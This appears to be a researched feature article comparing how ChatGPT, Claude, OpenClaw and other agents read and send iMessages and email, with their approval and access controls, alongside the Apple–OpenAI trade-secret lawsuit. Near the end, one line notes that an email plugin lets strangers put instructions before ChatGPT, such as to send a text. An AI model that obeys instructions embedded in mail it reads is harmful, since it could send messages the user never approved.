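Claude had also been sending email for longer than that. On 7 July, Anthropic updated its Microsoft 365 connector so that Claude could draft, send and organise email. Few individuals could have used it, because two administrators had to approve it, one for the organisation's Microsoft accounts and one for its Claude workspace.

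The August update brought this to Gmail. In July, Anthropic's documentation still said that the Gmail connector was read-only and that Claude couldn't create, send or modify emails. Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) explains that Claude could previously summarise messages and pick out things to do, but couldn't respond. After the update, users could ask Claude to write and send a reply to a thread, forward emails, or manage files in Google Drive.

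The question of approval came up here too. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, reports that Claude can send a reply the user hasn't seen. The headline is accurate, but by default Claude asks before it sends, replies or forwards. Users can change this setting, though on Team and Enterprise plans the workspace's owners decide whether members may do so. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* suggests testing the feature first.

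OpenAI's plugin lets users waive approval for one conversation at a time. Claude's Gmail setting seems to apply to a type of action, judging by the support page Schoon quotes. If so, someone who wants quick replies to one colleague would have to let Claude reply to everyone without asking. ChatGPT's approach is safer for someone who trusts the assistant with messages to their partner but not to their boss.

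The two features suit different people. Claude's Gmail connector requires a paid plan but works through the user's Google account, so it doesn't require a Mac. People on ChatGPT's free plan can use OpenAI's plugin if they have a compatible Mac.

### Texting the assistant itself

iClarified reports that users can't text instructions to ChatGPT through OpenAI's plugin. Anthropic has a separate plugin that allows this for Claude Code, its programming agent. After setting it up, users can text Claude from any device with iMessage and get an answer in the same thread.

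Anthropic's plugin takes more technical skill to set up than OpenAI's. The user installs it, gives the terminal Full Disk Access and types a command that starts a guided configuration. They then send themselves a request by iMessage, and Claude Code works on it and replies. For example, someone on a train could ask whether a long test run had finished, as long as their Mac was on and Claude Code was running.

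The owner also decides who else can talk to Claude. Anthropic describes three main options:

- Self-chat only, which makes Claude answer only the owner.
- An allowlist, in which the owner enters the phone numbers or Apple IDs of approved people.
- Pairing, in which the owner approves a new person with a code that expires after an hour.

Claude can take part in group chats too, and the owner can set it to respond only when somebody addresses it. A "static mode" locks the access rules when the program starts, for times when the owner is away. The plugin also blocks Claude from sending files from the plugin's own configuration folders, because they might reveal who has access.

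These controls in Anthropic's Claude Code plugin limit who can give the agent work, while ChatGPT's send confirmation asks the user to check what goes out and to whom. An approved friend could text a question and receive Claude's reply from the owner's account without the owner reading it first. That may be fine for a shared coding project, but it would be odd in a conversation with family.

The Claude Code plugin partly answers Caswell's objection about the iPhone, because a user can start a request from the phone, but it doesn't cover her example. Anthropic describes the plugin as a way to chat with Claude and get replies, and doesn't mention starting a conversation with someone else. A user who texts "tell Sam I'm late" might only get a reply from Claude.

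By November 2026, people had installed this plugin 15,728 times. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a figure for its own plugin, so there is no good way to tell which company's texting tools more people use.

### Other assistants that could send texts

Caswell's claim was about every AI assistant, not only Claude. OpenClaw, the open-source agent, could send and receive iMessages by June 2026. Like the Claude Code plugin, it lets people text the agent. By default, the owner has to approve each new person who sends it a direct message before that person can give it instructions.

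Group chats need more setup. OpenClaw checks whether the sender has permission and then whether the owner has registered the group, and it ignores the message if either check fails. The owner can also write separate instructions for each group. Examples in the documentation include using British spelling and keeping replies under three sentences.

OpenClaw also depends less on one computer than OpenAI's plugin does. Its main program can run on Linux or Windows and connect to a Mac signed in to Messages, which it needs only for sending and receiving messages.

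Hermes Agent, another agent with a free software licence, includes texting instructions by default. Its developer, Nous Research, had published them by June 2026 and describes them as a way to send and receive iMessages and SMS messages on a Mac. Hermes and OpenClaw share much of their texting software, since both use a small command-line tool called imsg to communicate with Messages.

Claude users also had an independent add-on. MCP Directory's *Mac Messages* lists a connector by the developer carterlasalle that reads and sends iMessages and SMS from Claude's desktop app. The connector can search message history without an exact wording match, which Anthropic's extension doesn't seem to do. It also handles group conversations and can check whether a contact has iMessage. The directory had listed it by May 2026.

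These tools contradict Caswell's claim that no other assistant could do what the plugin does, even if they are hard to install. A consumer comparison might reasonably leave them out, since installing OpenClaw involves typing commands and editing a configuration file, which few people will do just to send a text. But Anthropic's extension would contradict even a narrower claim about add-ons that big AI companies make themselves.

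### How the products compare

The table covers the products' own Messages add-ons and leaves out general computer use. The Claude extension's need for Full Disk Access and the Claude Code plugin's need for Automation are both inferred from how macOS protects the message history.

| | ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin | Claude's iMessage extension | iMessage plugin for Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
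| Installation | From the plugin directory in the desktop app | From the connector directory in the desktop app | Plugin, then terminal commands | Terminal commands and a configuration file |
| macOS permissions | Full Disk Access, Automation, Contacts, perhaps Accessibility | Automation, Contacts, probably Full Disk Access | Full Disk Access, probably Automation | Full Disk Access, Automation |
| Approval | For each text, unless the user has waived it for that chat | macOS permissions; the directory describes no check on each text | Owner chooses who can text Claude | Owner chooses who can text the agent |
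| Where it runs | Apple silicon Macs | Macs | Macs, with requests by text from other devices | A Mac for Messages; the main program can run elsewhere |
| Can the user text the assistant? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maintainer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Open-source project |

On the approval row, Anthropic's directory and tutorial don't describe a confirmation box for texts, but that doesn't prove Claude sends them without one. Anthropic says more generally that Claude reads only the conversations the user allows. Anyone trying the extension can check for a confirmation box by having Claude send the first text to their own number.

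All four products depend on the same basic access to the Mac. Like Claude, OpenAI's plugin relies on AppleScript and on permissions that any Mac app can request. Ari Weinstein of OpenAI called the plugin a "native integration" with iMessage in a post quoted by tbreak, though the phrase could suggest a closer connection to Messages than Claude has.

### What advantage does ChatGPT have?

Search is probably ChatGPT's biggest advantage over Claude here. OpenAI designed its plugin to look through many conversations at once, which helps when a user remembers that somebody recommended a plumber but not who did. Anthropic lists tools for reading messages and finding contacts but none for searching the whole history. Claude could perhaps read one thread after another until it found the recommendation, but that would be slow and would involve reading many irrelevant messages. The independent Mac Messages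 add-on narrows this gap, but the user has to trust another developer with their texts.

OpenAI also states more clearly which texts its plugin covers. It lists iMessage, SMS and RCS, while Anthropic's directory lists only iMessage. The difference may be more in wording than in ability, because the Mac stores all three kinds of text in the same database. A person whose friends mostly have Android phones would still do well to test Claude's extension before relying on it.

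ChatGPT's controls over sending are another advantage, at least going by the companies' descriptions. Anthropic hasn't described anything for its extension as detailed as the per-chat approvals in OpenAI's plugin. These controls could matter more than search to someone who wants help with texts but worries about what might be sent.

OpenAI also made its feature much easier to discover, with an announcement that MacRumors and others covered widely. Claude's extension was already a year old, yet an experienced reviewer apparently didn't know about it. People get little use from a feature they don't know about, so Caswell's article may describe the ordinary user's experience fairly well even though it is wrong about what Claude could do.

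None of this shows that ChatGPT handles texts better than Claude once both assistants are connected. A useful comparison would give them the same message history and the same requests. Some requests could be simple, such as sending a short text to one person. Others could test the cases most likely to go wrong, such as a dinner plan that changed twice, two contacts called Sam, or an address in a group chat from last year. The tester would count wrong answers, wrong recipients, and the prompts the user had to approve.

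### Claude on the iPhone

On the iPhone, Claude was ahead in one respect, as Caswell had written days earlier. Tom's Guide's *5 features that give Claude the edge over ChatGPT* explains that Claude's iPhone app can prepare a text and show it to the user for review, and iOS then passes it to Messages. Caswell wrote that ChatGPT had no such direct connection to Apple's everyday apps.

This also contradicts her claim in the later article, published on 21 August, that Claude users still had to move a reply into Messages themselves. On the phone, they didn't have to. Claude apparently can't search the user's conversations there to work out what the reply should say, or at least Caswell doesn't describe it doing so. A user who asks it to text Sam about the time they agreed on would have to supply the time.

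Claude users may be able to reach Messages from a phone indirectly, by having Claude on the phone pass a request to Claude on the Mac, where Messages is available. In March 2026, Anthropic let Pro and Max users assign tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop app, and soon afterwards it let Claude use the computer while the owner was away. Anthropic doesn't offer texting as an example, and the Mac would have to stay awake, so this is more a possible workaround for patient users than a substitute for a phone feature.

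By December 2026, Claude's options for Messages were still the desktop extension, the Claude Code plugin and the iPhone app's drafts, and there was no sign of a new Anthropic feature to match OpenAI's plugin. A Mac owner who already pays for Claude and only wants it to read and answer a thread can try the extension before switching. Someone who often needs to search years of old texts has a better reason to choose ChatGPT.

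## What does the plugin mean for Apple and OpenAI?

The plugin puts ChatGPT inside one of Apple's most personal apps without requiring a deal with Apple. That was useful to OpenAI in August 2026, because Apple had sued it six weeks before the release. The lawsuit is about hardware secrets, and winning on any of the reported claims would not let Apple disable the plugin. Apple could disable it by changing macOS, but most such changes would also break other companies' software.

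### From partners to rivals

Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024 that they would bring ChatGPT to the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Siri, Apple's assistant, can pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agrees. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Apple's headquarters for the announcement.

The deal left both companies free to pursue other plans. When Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued them both over it in 2025, Apple's lawyers answered that the agreement was "expressly not exclusive", PYMNTS reported. In May 2025, OpenAI bought former Apple designer Jony Ive's hardware startup, io, for $6.4 billion, which made it a likely competitor to Apple in devices. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini models to help run Siri and its other AI features.

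Neither move ended the Siri arrangement. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that the companies were still partners on ChatGPT in Apple's products when Apple sued.

A Mac owner can use ChatGPT through Siri or through the Messages plugin. In Siri, Apple decides when ChatGPT gets a request and sets some of the terms for the data. OpenAI designs the Messages plugin and the user grants it access, so Apple can influence it only through the rules of macOS.

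### What the lawsuit is about

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, one day after OpenAI launched the desktop app that would later run the plugin, though the timing looks like a coincidence. The complaint concerns unreleased Apple products and also names io, engineer Chang Liu and OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan. Apple alleges that Tan and Liu, both former Apple employees, directed Apple staff who were interviewing at OpenAI to reveal details of unreleased devices, components and suppliers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sues OpenAI for Stealing Trade Secrets to Build AI Hardware* (2026).

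Hiring Apple's engineers isn't illegal in itself. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that California lets employees leave for a competitor, even if hundreds of them do. He thought OpenAI would have a problem if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

OpenAI denied that in a 3 August blog post, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). It wrote that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It also argued that Apple employees had asked Liu for help finding files after he left, and published their iMessages as evidence.

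The messages support that part of OpenAI's story. In February, for example, a former colleague asked Liu to remind him about a piece of Apple technology and to suggest an engineer who might know more. But OpenAI selected the messages, and they don't cover what Tan asked for in job interviews. They also show Liu discussing Apple's technical plans after he had left. In March, someone who had been added to one of these threads called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

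Two days after the post, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that Tan had followed ordinary recruiting practice and that Liu was trying to help a former colleague, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

Apple filed its response on 19 August, the day before the plugin came out. It objected to the text messages and other material that OpenAI had attached, because at this stage a judge normally considers only whether the complaint's allegations, if true, would amount to a case. OpenAI had called its own innocent explanation of Tan's conduct "at least equally plausible". According to MacRumors, Apple replied that a case goes ahead when there are two competing plausible explanations.

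### The case since August

On 31 August, OpenAI opposed Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information before a trial. OpenAI blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures" for any leak. The same day, Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence.

The judge, Edward Davila, seemed more sympathetic to Apple. At a hearing on 14 October he said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But he said Apple's proposal to inspect every device and repository that held its secrets was a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer said the company would limit the inspections to a few people.

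The same day, Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images, or exact copies, of 14 employees' devices. Apple now says the court has "ordered" OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. Both could be true, since judges often turn an agreement into an order. Neither the agreement nor the judge's comments are a finding that OpenAI stole anything.

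OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of taking its trade secrets and of "coercing and threatening" suppliers that work with both companies (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets*). The theft claim grew out of an October allegation that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said at the time that it had found nothing to substantiate this. In a statement, Apple called the countersuit "a transparent attempt to distract from the substance of Apple's lawsuit" (Tsai, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple*).

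One of the twelve counterclaims is more closely related to the plugin. It accuses Apple of reading a former engineer's iMessages, according to Pritchard (2026) in *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud*. If the engineer is Liu, the messages OpenAI published in August give some background. A few days after leaving Apple, Liu warned a former colleague to sign out of Liu's iMessage account on a laptop because texts about his new job might appear there. The colleague apologised and promised not to look at anything else. The exchange suggests that someone at Apple could have read Liu's texts, but it doesn't show that anyone did.

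The risk he described exists even without AI. A Mac that stays signed in to someone's account can keep receiving their messages in readable form, and a colleague can open them as easily as ChatGPT can.

Davila has set the trial for July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). Apple filed again at the end of November about how and when it thinks OpenAI took its secrets. A win for Apple could hamper OpenAI's planned devices, the first of which is reportedly a doughnut-shaped smart speaker, but it wouldn't give Apple a say over which Mac apps can read texts. If OpenAI won, Apple would still be free to change macOS.

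### Did Apple have any part in the plugin?

Apple doesn't seem to have been involved in the plugin. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Mac App Can Now Control iMessage, Which Apple Probably Won’t Like* reported that Apple didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg. Apple also didn't immediately respond to Fortune, and it doesn't seem to have commented on the plugin since.

Apple's silence doesn't show that it approves of the plugin or that it will soon block it. Apple scans Mac apps from outside its App Store for malware before they can open normally, a process called notarisation, but passing the scan doesn't mean that Apple likes what an app does. Gizmodo's prediction that Apple "probably won't like" the plugin is a guess, though a reasonable one given the lawsuit and Apple's protectiveness about iMessage.

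### Why Beeper Mini was different

Gizmodo supports its guess with the story of Beeper Mini, an app that let Android users send iMessages. Its developers had worked out how an iPhone communicates with Apple's iMessage service and made the app do the same. They released it on 5 December 2023, and it stopped working within days. Apple said it had blocked techniques that used fake credentials to get into iMessage. Beeper found several workarounds, but Apple kept breaking them, and Beeper gave up before the end of the month.

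Apple could act that quickly because Beeper Mini connected to Apple's own servers. Those servers control which devices can use iMessage, so Apple only had to make their checks stricter. iPhone users didn't need to install anything.

ChatGPT passes a text to the Messages app and doesn't connect to iMessage itself. Messages then sends the text from a real Mac with a real Apple account, so it should look the same to Apple's servers as one the user typed. Apple might notice an account that sent thousands of texts an hour, but not one that sent an occasional text to say the user is running late.

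BlueBubbles is a closer precedent. Like Beeper Mini, this open-source program brings iMessage to Android phones, but it works through the user's own Mac, where it reads the message history and sends texts through Messages. It needs Full Disk Access, as ChatGPT does. Apple has left it alone for years, which suggests the company objects much more to outside software connecting to its servers than to software that a Mac owner has installed. However, BlueBubbles is a hobbyist project, and Apple may be less tolerant of a rival with hundreds of millions of users.

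Blocking Beeper also hurt Apple politically. The US Justice Department cited the episode in the antitrust lawsuit it filed against Apple in March 2024. OpenAI already accuses Apple of competing unfairly, and a block aimed at ChatGPT would give its lawyers another complaint.

### How Apple could restrict it

Apple would have to change the Mac itself. It hasn't announced any of the changes below, and their effects are inferred from how macOS works.

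| Change | Effect on the plugin | What else it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| A separate permission for the message history | Users would have to approve ChatGPT again | Backup and export programs, until their users approve them too |
| No access to the history for outside apps | No searching or summarising | Backup and export programs, BlueBubbles, OpenClaw, probably Claude's extension |
| No sending by AppleScript | The plugin would lose its most likely way to send | People's own scripts, and the same rival tools |
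| Stricter limits on Accessibility | Perhaps some loss of control over Messages | Outside software that disabled people use to operate a Mac |
| Revoking OpenAI's signing certificate | The whole ChatGPT app could stop opening | Everyone who uses ChatGPT or Codex on a Mac |

A separate permission is the mildest of these and could even help OpenAI. It would let users share their texts without giving access to everything else that Full Disk Access covers, which would answer one of the main objections to the plugin. Apple could also make macOS request permission again periodically, as it has done since 2024 for apps that record the screen. This would remind people who had installed the plugin and forgotten about it.

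Closing the message history to outside apps would be far more disruptive. People use export programs to save conversations with a parent who has died, or to print a thread for a court case. Apple could exempt its own Time Machine backups, but other backup software would no longer be able to copy the texts.

Removing the AppleScript command for sending would do less damage, because fewer people depend on it. Apple has cut back scripting in Messages before, when it removed the ability to run a user's script whenever a text arrived. But removing the send command wouldn't necessarily stop ChatGPT from sending texts, because its Computer Use feature can click the Send button. To prevent that, Apple would have to hide the button from Accessibility, which would also stop some people who can't use a mouse or keyboard from sending texts.

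Only the last change in the table is aimed at OpenAI alone. Developers sign their Mac apps with a certificate from Apple, and macOS can refuse to open an app once Apple has revoked its certificate. Apple uses this power mainly against malware. Revoking OpenAI's certificate would be an extreme response to an optional feature that asks for permission several times, and a court might not allow it. In 2020, during Apple's dispute with Epic Games over payments in Fortnite, a federal judge let Apple keep the game out of its store but stopped it from cutting off Epic's access to the developer tools it needed for Unreal Engine, which many other companies relied on.

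A rule would be easiest for Apple to defend if it covered every app and Apple could present it as a privacy measure. Such a rule would come in a macOS update, so people who depend on the plugin have more reason to read Apple's update notes than to follow the trial.

### Siri as a competitor

Apple also has a commercial reason to care about the plugin. According to Gizmodo, Bloomberg described Siri AI, Apple's upcoming assistant for macOS 27 and iOS 27, as a direct competitor to it. In June 2024, at the event where it announced the ChatGPT partnership, Apple promised a Siri that could draw on users' messages and emails to answer questions such as when their mother's flight would land. Apple postponed those features in March 2025 and still had not released the new assistant when OpenAI released the plugin.

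People might ask ChatGPT to find flight details in an old text. Apple's version of this feature has some advantages. Apple makes both Siri and Messages, so it can connect them without asking the user to give an outside app Full Disk Access. It can also connect them on the iPhone, where no such permission exists and ChatGPT can't read the message history.

Apple also handles privacy differently. When Apple and Google announced the Gemini deal, they said Apple's AI features would keep running on the user's device and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers for harder requests. Apple says it doesn't store the data it processes there or let its staff see it, and it allows outside researchers to inspect the software. OpenAI hasn't offered anything comparable for the Messages plugin. But when Siri sends a friend's text to Apple's servers, the friend has no more say in it than they would with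 ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had the advantage of being available in August 2026, when someone with an Apple silicon Mac could use it to search their texts. Apple had first shown Siri doing something similar more than two years earlier. ChatGPT Work can also do more than search, for instance by turning a group chat about a holiday into a spreadsheet of who owes what.

This competition makes a ban harder for Apple to justify. If Apple blocked outside apps from reading message history but let Siri keep its access, the rule might well protect people's privacy, but it would also remove a competitor. Apple's treatment of Beeper raised the same suspicion.

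### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI kept building on Apple's services during the lawsuit. On 27 October 2026, less than two weeks after Davila's comments about the injunction, it released plugins for iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar.

Apple has less room to object to OpenAI's email and calendar plugins. It already lets outside programs connect to both services through open standards, IMAP for email and CalDAV for calendars, but has no equivalent for Messages. IMAP, for example, lets someone read iCloud mail in Microsoft Outlook. If OpenAI's plugins connect the same way, Apple couldn't shut off that access without also cutting off other email and calendar programs.

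The calendar plugin also fills a gap in the original release, because the dinner prompt that OpenAI suggested in August needs a calendar as well as Messages. People who keep their appointments in iCloud can now give ChatGPT access to both.

The mail plugin also gives strangers another way to put instructions in front of ChatGPT, including instructions to send a text.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any major change to the Messages plugin itself between August and early December.
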